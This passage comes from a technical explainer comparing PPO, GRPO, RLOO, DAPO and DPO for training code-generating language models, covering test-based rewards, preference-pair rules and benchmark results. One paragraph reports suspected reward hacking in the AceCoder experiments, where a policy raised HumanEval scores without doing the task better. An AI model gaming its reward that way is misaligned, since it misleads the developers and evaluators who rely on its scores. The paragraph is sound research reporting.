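and the program's reward arrives at the last token. With β = 0.1, a token that the reference model gives a probability of 0.3 and the policy gives 0.9 costs 0.11. The charge can also be negative. A token that has gone from 0.6 to 0.3 earns back 0.07.

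Over a whole program, these per-token penalties sum to β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, which is DPO's implicit reward. Under the best policy, the reward minus this penalty equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ for every program written for prompt $x$. Since all these programs score the same, the advantages are zero and the policy stops changing.

### The value network

PPO's second network, called the value network or critic, supplies the baseline by predicting the final reward from the tokens written so far. Developers train it alongside the policy by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and an estimate of the reward that followed.

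Predicting at every token makes it possible to locate a program's mistake. Program B in the odd-numbers task is correct up to `i % 2 == 0` and then closes the bracket too soon. Suppose the value network predicts 0.17 at the start, which is the policy's pass rate, and 0.5 when the program reaches `i % 2 == 0`. For simplicity, this example treats the program as two steps and leaves out the KL penalty.

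| | Writing as far as `i % 2 == 0` | Closing the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the step | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Prediction or reward after it | 0.50 | 0 |
| Change (δ) | +0.33 | −0.50 |
| Advantage with λ = 0 | +0.33 | −0.50 |
| Advantage with λ = 0.5 | +0.08 | −0.50 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | −0.17 | −0.50 |

The last three rows come from generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Without discounting of later rewards, its formula is

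$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $V_t$ is the prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ the reward that arrives with it. At λ = 0 the advantage depends entirely on the network's predictions, and the sound beginning of program B gets credit. At λ = 1 it is the final reward minus the prediction, so the beginning takes blame for a mistake that came later. Low values of λ give precise credit if the network is accurate and misleading credit if it isn't. High values are noisier but rely on it less. The default in OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, the documentation for a teaching implementation, is 0.97.

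### The clipped ratio

Writing programs is slow, so PPO usually makes several updates on one batch. After the first update the programs no longer come from the current policy, and PPO corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch, which is a different model from the reference. The ratio starts at 1. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

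$$\min\big(w_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2 there are four interesting cases.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No further push up |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Push up continues |
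| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No further push down |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Push down continues |

When the clipped term is the smaller one, it is constant and its gradient is zero, so clipping stops an update that has already gone far enough in the intended direction. The formula takes a minimum so that updates can still correct a change in the wrong direction. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective.

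PPO's limit only removes the incentive to move the policy further, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, and neither the ratio nor the KL divergence has a hard ceiling. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates for other tokens can still push a ratio past 1.2. OpenAI's implementation also stops updating on a batch once the approximate KL divergence from the old policy grows too large. An older algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, explicitly constrains how far the policy moves, but its computation is more involved.

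### RLOO and GRPO: other samples as the baseline

The value network has to learn to predict scores from half-written programs. It is simpler to estimate the expected score on a task by generating several complete programs and looking at their scores.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does this most directly. Each program's baseline is the average reward of the other programs in its group. Excluding the program's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that program, so the gradient estimate remains correct on average.

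GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, including the program itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{S}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of program $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $S$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Every token of program $i$ gets this advantage. The rest of the objective uses PPO's clipped ratio, but the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss instead of being subtracted from the reward.

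Suppose the policy writes eight programs for a task, and each program gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If two pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Method | Each passing program | Each failing program |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |

For RLOO, a passing program has one pass among the other seven, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7. A failing program has two, so its advantage is 0 − 2/7. Both advantages are 8/7 times the figures in the middle row. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that this factor is $G/(G-1)$ for any group of size $G$. A slightly different learning rate removes the difference.

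In all three rows, a pass counts three times as much as a failure, and there are three times as many failures, so the advantages add up to zero. This partly makes up for the loss of token-level credit. GRPO gives the sound beginning of program B the same negative advantage as its mistake, but passing programs with the same beginning raise its probability again. If all eight programs start with the same tokens, the effects on those tokens cancel, as long as the loss weights every token equally.

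### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards only changes the size of the step for a single task, but it also changes how much weight each task gets relative to the others. Bay and Yearick show that with right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update for a task, before clipping, is the average gradient of the passing programs minus that of the failing ones, multiplied by the standard deviation. Without the division, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared.

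| Passes out of eight | Multiplier in GRPO | Multiplier without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Under GRPO, an evenly split task gets 1.5 times the multiplier of a task with one pass, compared with 2.3 times without the division. The division therefore gives more relative weight to very hard and very easy tasks. Without it, training maximises the pass rate $p$. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) proves that with the division and large groups, training instead maximises the arcsine of $\sqrt{p}$. Going from a 5% to a 6% pass rate raises this objective about 2.2 times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

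Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right") drops the division because its developers consider this weighting a bias, but it is unclear whether the weighting does harm. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 artificial tasks and no language model, GRPO improved on the hardest tasks while Dr. GRPO stalled. Developers who care about hard problems might want the extra weight, though it also goes to nearly solved problems.

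### Other changes to GRPO

The original GRPO also divides each program's contribution by its length. A failing program with an advantage of −0.58 then receives a penalty of about 0.012 per token if it has 50 tokens, and a tenth of that if it has 500. This smaller penalty per token can teach the policy to write longer programs when they fail. Dr. GRPO removes this division as well. DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation) divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, so every token has equal weight. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes DAPO's version as more stable and as the standard loss in common RL packages.

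DAPO's name refers to two further changes. "Decoupled clip" means separate lower and upper limits on the ratio, $1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$, in the notation of *PR2* (2026), which uses the same rule. With a single ε of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 stops being pushed up once it reaches 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. Good but rare choices therefore grow slowly, and the policy's samples lose variety. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 has an effect that compounds over batches. The probability of a token that reached the limit in each of 20 batches would grow 139-fold instead of 38-fold.

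When every program in a group passes or every program fails, all the advantages are zero. DAPO's "dynamic sampling" discards these groups and samples more tasks until the batch is full.

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) uses one ratio for the entire program, because the reward also applies to the entire program. PPO and GRPO instead correct each token separately, and since each correction is based on a single sampled token, noise accumulates over a long program. GSPO also clips either the whole program or none of it. Its ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, because their product would grow too large in long programs. If every token in a 200-token program has become 1% more likely, the product is 7.3 and the geometric mean is 1.01.

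Recipes that drop the KL penalty don't need a reference model. Chu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that critics, reference models and KL control may be unnecessary for language models, which start RL with strong abilities from pretraining. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a tuning study on reasoning tasks, found that GRPO did best with a small KL penalty (β = 0.0075 and 0.01) and that too strong a penalty held back learning.

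### A recipe for code from 2026

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, combined several of these changes to train models of 8 and 32 billion parameters on programming problems.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Programs per task | 8 |
| Reward | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 |
| Advantage | Reward minus group average, with no division by the standard deviation |
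| KL penalty | None |
| Clipping limits | 0.2 below, 0.25 above |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 in training, 0.2 in evaluation |

Under these settings, the group with two passes gives advantages of +0.75 and −0.25, and the update stops pushing up a token's probability once its ratio reaches 1.25. The researchers chose the higher upper limit to keep the samples varied. Their version of GRPO is asynchronous, so it generates programs while the policy is being updated. Some programs therefore come from a slightly older policy, and the ratio has to correct for that too.

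The experiments varied the training problems and kept the algorithm fixed, so they show that the recipe works but not which parts of it are needed. Increasing the number of real problems from 25,000 to 81,000 barely improved scores, because they levelled off early as the policy's samples became less varied. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000 real ones improved results on LiveCodeBench.

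Sancaktar and colleagues trained models in separate runs, each on one difficulty level. Medium problems gave the best balance between fast learning and good results on new problems. On hard problems, the models rarely wrote a passing program to learn from. These results agree only loosely with Bay and Yearick's formula, in which the multiplier is largest when a group is evenly split, because Sancaktar and colleagues measured difficulty by the pass rate of a different model from the ones they trained.

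### How close GRPO is to DPO

Consider the smallest possible group, with two programs. If both pass or both fail, there is no update. If one passes, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the update before clipping and length division is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

This expression differs from DPO's gradient only in the factor in front of the bracket, which is ½ here and $\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\big)$ in DPO.

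Larger groups work the same way. Two passing and six failing programs form 12 pass-fail pairs, and the GRPO update is 0.43 times the average of the 12 brackets. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves in general that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, GRPO and DPO add up the same pairwise differences with different positive weights.

In *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO succeeds because it contrasts programs that pass with programs that fail. The usual explanation is that a large group gives an accurate baseline. Two programs that a model writes for the same task tend to have similar gradients, so subtracting one gradient from the other removes much of the noise they share. If the argument is right, two programs per task might be enough.

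Wu and colleagues tested this on mathematics with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, using an eighth of the samples. However, one small reasoning model solved only 46.8% of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition within 32 attempts when trained with groups of two, compared with 56.4% with groups of 16. On code, Wu and colleagues report only a curve of rewards during one training run. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 on mathematics and found that small groups were better when compute was limited and large groups were better when it was plentiful. Groups of two look like a way to save compute, but the evidence doesn't support them as a general replacement for larger groups.

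The gradients are similar, but the pairs come from different sources. In GRPO, the current policy writes both programs. If it passes a task with probability $p$, a group of two contains one passing and one failing program with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 28% at a pass rate of 0.17 and under 10% at 0.95. The task therefore contributes less to training as the policy learns to solve it, and the average update for groups of two exactly equals the gradient of the pass rate. Offline DPO reuses the same stored pairs in every pass through the data. A pair's weight shrinks only when its margin grows, even if the policy no longer writes anything like the failing program.

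Online DPO closes most of this gap. If the developer also replaces the reference model with the current policy at every step, both implicit rewards are zero at each update, the DPO weight is always 0.5, and the gradient for a pair matches that of two-program GRPO up to a constant. With a fixed reference model, the weights still differ because DPO's weight depends on how far the policy has already moved on each pair since training began, whereas the weight in GRPO without a KL penalty does not.

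The equivalence also depends on rewards that are only right or wrong. Suppose the reward is the share of tests passed, and four programs score 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. GRPO gives the program that scores 0.9 a positive advantage and the one that scores 0.5 a negative advantage, each in proportion to its distance from the average of 0.6. DPO uses only which program in a pair scored higher, so it does not distinguish a pair scoring 0.9 and 1 from a pair scoring 0 and 1.

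## What changes when tests, not people, supply the labels?

With tests as the judge, a script turns each program into a label, and no person needs to read the program. The script works in five steps:

1. It extracts the code from the model's response, which may also contain explanation.
2. It loads the program in a sandbox with a time limit.
3. It runs the program on each test input and compares the output with the expected answer.
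4. It records whether the program failed to compile, crashed, ran out of time or finished, and how many tests it passed.
5. It converts this record into a number for RL, or into a place in a preference pair for DPO.

Miao and colleagues built their DPO pairs this way, using problems and tests from competitive programming sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces. The first four steps are the same for DPO and RL, but the fifth determines how much of the record the policy can learn from.

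### Reward scales for RL

The simplest reward is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. Another is the fraction of tests passed. A third depends on the type of error, as in CodeRL, where rewards range from −1 to +1. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) combines the last two. It gives 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without a crash and 0.6 for producing any output, then adds as much as 0.4 depending on the fraction of tests passed.

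The table applies all four scales to five attempts at the odd-numbers task, which has three tests.

| Program | Tests passed | All or nothing | Fraction | CodeRL | SecureCodeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A (correct) | 3 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Program B (no check for odd numbers) | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.3 | 0.87 |
| Always returns 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.3 | 0.73 |
| Misspelled variable name, so it crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
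| Missing bracket, so it doesn't compile | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose a GRPO group consists of the four wrong programs. With the all-or-nothing reward, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing. If the reward is instead the fraction of tests passed, the advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Training then makes program B more likely, which may be a step towards program A, but it also makes the program that always returns 0 more likely.

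Partial credit seems to speed up learning without raising the final level much. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed with an all-or-nothing reward, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with GRPO. The fractional reward sped up early progress, but by the end it was only slightly ahead on pass@1 and was behind on pass@k for larger k. The two runs solved nearly the same training tasks, differing on only 97. *Beyond Binary* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of partial success, because all-or-nothing rewards leave so many programs with no credit.

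Reward scales based on error type vary between papers. Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give −0.1 for failed tests and add a separate reward of −0.5 for exceeding the time limit. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses CodeRL's scale where tests exist and otherwise gives +1 to anything that compiles, which would give programs A and B the same reward. *RLTF* (2023) also uses the location of the error. It penalises the line that contains a misspelled name, but the whole program for a timeout.

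Miao and colleagues object that CodeRL's scale is too coarse, since a program with one syntax error scores the same as one with many. Scoring programs by the fraction of tests they pass doesn't always fix this. In one of their examples, the program must return 0 if the digits of the smallest number in a list have an odd sum, and 1 otherwise. One wrong program computes the digit sum correctly but swaps the two answers, so it fails every test. A second wrong program checks only whether the smallest number is odd, which gives the right answer for some inputs by luck. The second program would therefore score higher, although the first needs only a tiny correction. After DPO training, the implicit reward was higher for the first program by 1.05. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO can learn fine distinctions from coarse labels, but they show only two such cases.

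Some rewards don't need tests. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four code models with GRPO on five rewards, including test results and static checking, which analyses a program without running it. They call static checking a strong alternative to tests, but its clearest gains came on two diffusion models, which refine a whole program over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. On HumanEval, the test reward raised Qwen2.5-Coder from 88.4% to 91.5%, while static checking lowered it to 85.4%. For Seed-Coder, scores under the two rewards differed by one problem. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results wherever they are available, with other signals only as a supplement.

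### Pairing rules for DPO

For DPO, the developer has to decide which programs to pair. Suppose the policy writes eight programs for a task. Two pass all the tests, three fail some and three crash.

| Rule | Pairs | Rejected program |
|---|---|---|
| A random pass with a random fail | 1 | Equally likely to be a crash or a near miss |
| The best with the worst, by fraction of tests passed | 1 | Always a crash |
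| Every pass with every fail | 12 | A crash in six pairs, a near miss in six |

Miao and colleagues use the random rule, as does *Integrating Symbolic Execution into the Fine-Tuning of Code-Generating LLMs* (2025), so every task with mixed results counts once. Pairing every passing program with every failing one gives more weight to evenly split tasks. With eight programs per task, a task with one pass yields 7 pairs and a task with four passes yields 16. GRPO without division by the standard deviation weights these two tasks in the same ratio. The extra pairs add less information than pairs of new programs would, because they reuse the same eight programs.

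Pairing the best program with the worst gives the widest gap in quality but may not teach the policy the most. If one program is correct and the other crashes, the policy can learn to avoid crashes without learning anything about the logic of the task. In chat training, *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that pairs of responses two standard deviations above and below the average reward beat best-with-worst pairs by about 3 percentage points. Pairs with small gaps did poorly.

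Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, applied a similar idea to code, though they used the pairs to train a reward model. The chosen program had to pass more than 80% of the tests, and its pass rate had to exceed the rejected program's by more than 40 percentage points. The rejected program had to pass at least one test, because many programs that passed none had only a small syntax error or a missing package. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), only 45% of tasks had a program that passed all of the model's own tests. Accepting programs that passed only some tests as the chosen ones gave more pairs, but a poorly chosen threshold made the trained model worse.

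A preference pair records neither the size of the gap between the two programs nor the difficulty of the task. A pass on a task where one in eight attempts succeeded therefore looks the same as a pass on a task where seven did.

The rule for ranking candidates can therefore matter a great deal. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) compared two rules using the same base model, the same candidates and 4,000 pairs each. One rule put a strict requirement first, and the other added up several scores with equal weight. The resulting policies scored 0.758 and 0.596, respectively, on a measure of success over 16 samples.

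### Tasks that teach nothing

With pass-or-fail labels, a task contributes to GRPO or DPO only if its group contains both a pass and a fail. If the policy passes with probability $p$ and writes $G$ programs independently, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the programs pass and that all of them fail.

| Pass rate | Mixed group with 8 programs | Mixed group with 32 programs |
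|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 81% |
| 0.17 | 77% | 99.7% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 97% |

Codex's pass rates on the three tasks in the first section are 0.005, 0.17 and 0.9. With groups of eight samples, about one group in 25 would give a signal on the hardest task. Larger groups help, but most groups of 32 would still give none.

A group of samples that all pass or all fail matters more in offline DPO than in RL. Offline DPO samples one group per task, so if that group isn't mixed, the task is missing from the whole run. RL can sample the task again. At a pass rate of 0.05, the chance of at least one mixed group of eight rises from 34% after one visit to 87% after five, even if the policy doesn't improve in the meantime.

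PPO with a value network is a partial exception because it compares each program's score with a prediction instead of with the rest of the group. If the network predicts a score of 0.17 and every program fails, the failures still get negative advantages. The update can make those programs less likely, but there is no correct program to reinforce.

One response is to choose tasks of useful difficulty. For RL, Zeng and colleagues kept the quarter of their questions with lower average pass rates and higher variance between programs. Another is to train on labels for single programs, as KTO does. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends KTO with labels for individual functions, which give more information about where a program went wrong.

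### Borrowing a reference solution

Developers can also keep the hardest tasks in the training data by using a correct program from elsewhere when every sampled program fails. Xu and colleagues sampled five programs for each APPS task and, when all five failed, used a solution from the dataset as the chosen program. At a pass rate of 0.05, all five would fail 77% of the time.

When the chosen program is a reference solution and the rejected one comes from the policy, the two can differ in style as well as correctness. If the reference solutions use one-letter variable names and the policy writes long comments, the DPO loss can fall because the policy stops writing comments. The policy may also give the reference solution a very low probability to begin with, and DPO can widen the margin by lowering the probability of the rejected program without making the reference solution likely.

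Miao and colleagues measured a related drawback by training each of two models on the other's preference pairs. DeepSeek-Coder scored 74.3% on MBPP before DPO, 76.5% after training on its own pairs and 73.5% after training on CodeQwen1.5's. CodeQwen1.5 still improved with DeepSeek-Coder's pairs, but less than with its own. Here both programs in each pair came from the same model. With borrowed solutions, only the chosen program comes from elsewhere, so a program's origin predicts its label, which may be worse.

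Training on human-written programs can still help on hard problems. Wu and colleagues applied an RL update to such programs in groups of four, each with at least one program that passed the tests and one that failed. On competition-level problems from APPS+, a variant of APPS, pass@1 for a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.42% to 2.67%, compared with 1.38% after SFT. SFT did better on introductory problems, with 9.21% against 7.72% for the RL update. The method still had to drop problems for which the dataset contained no correct solution.

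### Certain labels and the KL penalty

Human comparisons are noisy, but if eight people in ten prefer one program to another, the split shows how strong the preference is. Except for programs that use random numbers or run close to the time limit, tests almost always give the same verdict, so a passing program beats a failing one with probability 1.

This is the case for which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO, because the KL penalty then has no effect. The penalty weakens gradually as labels become more certain. Suppose that a passing program beats a failing one with probability $q$. The Bradley–Terry model then requires a reward gap of $\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)$. The best policy multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, which gives

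$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows the result for a reference model that passes 25% of the time.

| Chance that a pass beats a fail | Reward gap | Best pass rate, β = 1 | Best pass rate, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 1 | 48% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 75% | 34% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 97% | 46% |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 99.7% | 57% |
| 1 | Infinite | 100% | 100% |

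The first row has a reward gap of 1, which is the gap when passing earns 1 and failing earns 0. The best pass rate under the shared objective with β = 1 is therefore 48%. DPO on test-labelled pairs corresponds to the last row, whatever the value of β.

A small dataset makes the problem worse for human labels. If eight in ten people would prefer program A but the developer asks only one, the data will probably show only a win for A, and the estimated $q$ will be 1 when the true value is 0.8. Test labels are already certain, so a small dataset doesn't introduce this error.

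In practice, the policy never reaches the last row. The weight in the DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so once the margin is large, each further unit takes roughly 2.7 times as many updates as the one before. Stopping training when the margin reaches 1 gives the same probability ratio between the two programs as optimising the shared objective with a 0/1 reward. A finite dataset also contains only a few of the possible failing programs, and the others become less likely only if the policy generalises from those few.

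The missing restraint also isn't obviously bad for code. If the tests are right, nobody wants a policy that still fails 52% of the time, and with β = 0.1 the optimal policy under the shared objective also passes more than 99.9% of the time. Side effects are a stronger worry, because the loss doesn't control which programs gain the probability that the failing ones lose. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) warns that DPO may end up with a policy that always gives the same answer, which would reduce the variety that pass@k depends on.

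### Reward models trained on test results

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RL with a reward model suffers less when labels are certain, because the reward model fits them imperfectly. The winner's reward then exceeds the loser's by only a finite amount, so the KL penalty still has an effect. This is one argument for training a reward model on test results, even though the tests could supply the reward directly. A reward model can also score programs for tasks without tests, and it can rank programs within a group that all pass or all fail.

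For CodeRL, Le and colleagues trained an early network of this kind to predict whether a program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass. They used its internal states to weight each token separately in the update.

Zeng and colleagues built preference pairs from test results on a larger scale with AceCoder. A language model rewrote existing coding questions and proposed about 20 tests for each, and they removed the tests that a stronger model's solution failed. This left 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each. They sampled 16 programs per question and applied the pairing thresholds described above. Only 46,618 questions produced any pairs, but these gave about 307,000 in total. They used the pairs to train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss.

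The reward model was good at picking the best of several programs. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9% across several coding benchmarks with one program per problem, and 48.9% when the 7-billion-parameter reward model chose from 32 programs per problem. The reward model was less convincing as a reward for RL. The table gives average benchmark scores for three Qwen models after RL with each kind of reward.

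| Starting model | Before RL | Reward model | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

The test reward did better than the reward model for both Coder models. For the base model, RL with the reward model raised HumanEval from 61.6% to 83.5% but lowered LiveCodeBench from 28.7% to 25.7%. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, where the policy learns to score well on the reward without doing the task better.

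To test where a code reward model is reliable, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten programs for each HumanEval problem, grouped programs with similar rewards and compared each group's average reward with the share of its programs that were correct. The $R^2$ was 0.886 for all the programs, as mentioned earlier, but fell to 0.454 when they kept only the highest-scoring program for each problem. The reward model could separate good programs from bad ones but was poor at ranking those it scored highest. Part of the drop is statistical, because a narrow range of rewards leaves less variation to explain. Averaging also makes the model look more reliable than it is for a single program. The fit hardly changed during RL, though, with an $R^2$ of 0.876 for programs from the final policy.

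In one example, two programs meant to convert a fraction to a decimal, with any repeating digits in brackets, got misleading rewards. The correct program got a low reward, apparently because it packed several operations into one line. The other got a high reward even though it put the opening bracket in the wrong place. It mixed two valid approaches, and each part looked right.

Despite such errors, a reward model can sometimes train a better policy than an exact check. On a set of school mathematics problems, Zhang and colleagues reached 84.1% with PPO and a reward model, compared with 82.1% when the reward was whether the final answer was correct. In *CodeScaler* (2026), a reward model for code consistently beat test rewards in RL, and training on 44,000 problems without any tests improved the base model by 14.64 points. These results conflict with most of the AceCoder results, so the quality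 of the reward model probably matters more than the choice between a reward model and tests.

A fixed reward model also has to score programs unlike those it was trained on, because the policy changes during training. *ExecuCritic* (2026) addresses this by training a critic alongside the policy, on the policy's latest programs. The critic writes a critique of each program and gives the program a score between 0 and 1, while the tests still determine whether it passes or fails.

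## Which method writes more correct code in direct comparisons?

When researchers train the same starting model with each method, the RL version usually writes more correct code than the DPO version. The lead ranges from nothing on short, easy functions to about 19 percentage points on competition problems. None of the experiments changed only the algorithm, so some of the lead comes from differences in data and training effort.

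Most of the evidence comes from four comparisons. Xu and colleagues trained CodeLlama models on competitive programming and used tests to judge the programs for both methods. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the reward filtering described earlier, compared DPO with several versions of PPO on a DeepSeek-Coder model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used general preference data and included coding among their evaluations. In *Afterburner*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to make programs more efficient and also measured how many of its programs passed the tests.

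| Starting model | RL algorithm and reward | Pairs for DPO | RL's lead on code, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | PPO, tests | The model's own programs plus solutions from the dataset | 5.4 to 19.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | PPO, reward model | The model's own programs | −0.3 to 6.8 |
| Tülu 2, 13 billion | PPO, reward model | General preference data | 0.5 to 6.6 |
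| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | GRPO, tests and measured efficiency | People's programs, ranked by efficiency | 5.3 |

The first row refers to iterative DPO. All four starting models date from 2023 or 2024 and are weak by current standards. None of the four papers reports results on LiveCodeBench. The PPO results especially are mainly of historical interest, because many developers have since moved to GRPO.

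### Competition problems with tests as the judge

Xu and colleagues found the largest gaps. On APPS, they gave PPO a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. For iterative DPO, they used the procedure described earlier, with five samples per task and a solution from the dataset when all five failed. The table shows pass@5, in per cent, for each of the three APPS difficulty levels.

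| Model size | Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | SFT | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| | Iterative DPO | 20.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| | PPO | 29.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 13 billion | SFT | 33.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| | Iterative DPO | 33.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| | PPO | 36.4 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 34 billion | SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| | Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| | PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

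Iterative DPO scored below SFT in all nine cases. PPO beat SFT clearly at 34 billion parameters, modestly at 13 billion and not at all at 7 billion. The 7-billion SFT model started only slightly behind the 13-billion one, so a shortage of passing programs to reinforce doesn't explain the 7-billion result well.

The result was more extreme on CodeContests, which has harder problems. The 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs per problem. Xu and colleagues ran them on the example tests in the problem description and submitted 10 to the hidden tests. A problem counted as solved if at least one of the 10 passed.

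| Method | Problems solved in the test set (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2 |
| Offline DPO | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2 |
| PPO | 22.4 |

The test set has 165 problems, so PPO solved about 37 and SFT about 25. PPO also scored higher than AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter DeepMind system that scored 16.4% and could answer in C++ as well as Python.

Offline DPO scored zero because its training broke down. It was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, none written by the model, and after one pass the model produced meaningless fragments of code. Iterative DPO's 3.2% is better evidence of how DPO would perform as developers would use it, but it is still far below SFT's score.

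### How much PPO depended on tuning

Xu and colleagues got their PPO results with a carefully tuned version, which they built by adding three changes, one at a time, to a basic implementation. The table shows pass@5 on APPS, in per cent, for the 34-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, for comparison | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
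| Plus advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| Plus large batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| Plus a moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which keeps the updates from growing with the scale of the reward. Larger batches (512 programs by default) average out more of the noise in the gradient. A moving reference model slowly follows the policy by keeping a running average of its parameters. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy changes, but no longer keeps it close to the SFT model permanently.

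Basic PPO scored 18.0% on introductory problems, against 34.2% for iterative DPO, which on its own would suggest that DPO is the better method for code. Normalisation only raised PPO to about the level of SFT, and most of the gain over SFT came from the other two changes.

The tuning also affected how many different problems the model could solve. On CodeContests, basic PPO raised pass@10 from 0.9% to 4.3% but lowered pass@1000 from 12.0% to 7.7%. The model became more reliable on a few problems but lost others that the SFT model occasionally solved. The fully tuned version raised both scores, to 6.8% and 21.4%. Some of its gain must therefore come from solutions that the SFT model would not have found within 1,000 attempts.

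### What DPO had to work with

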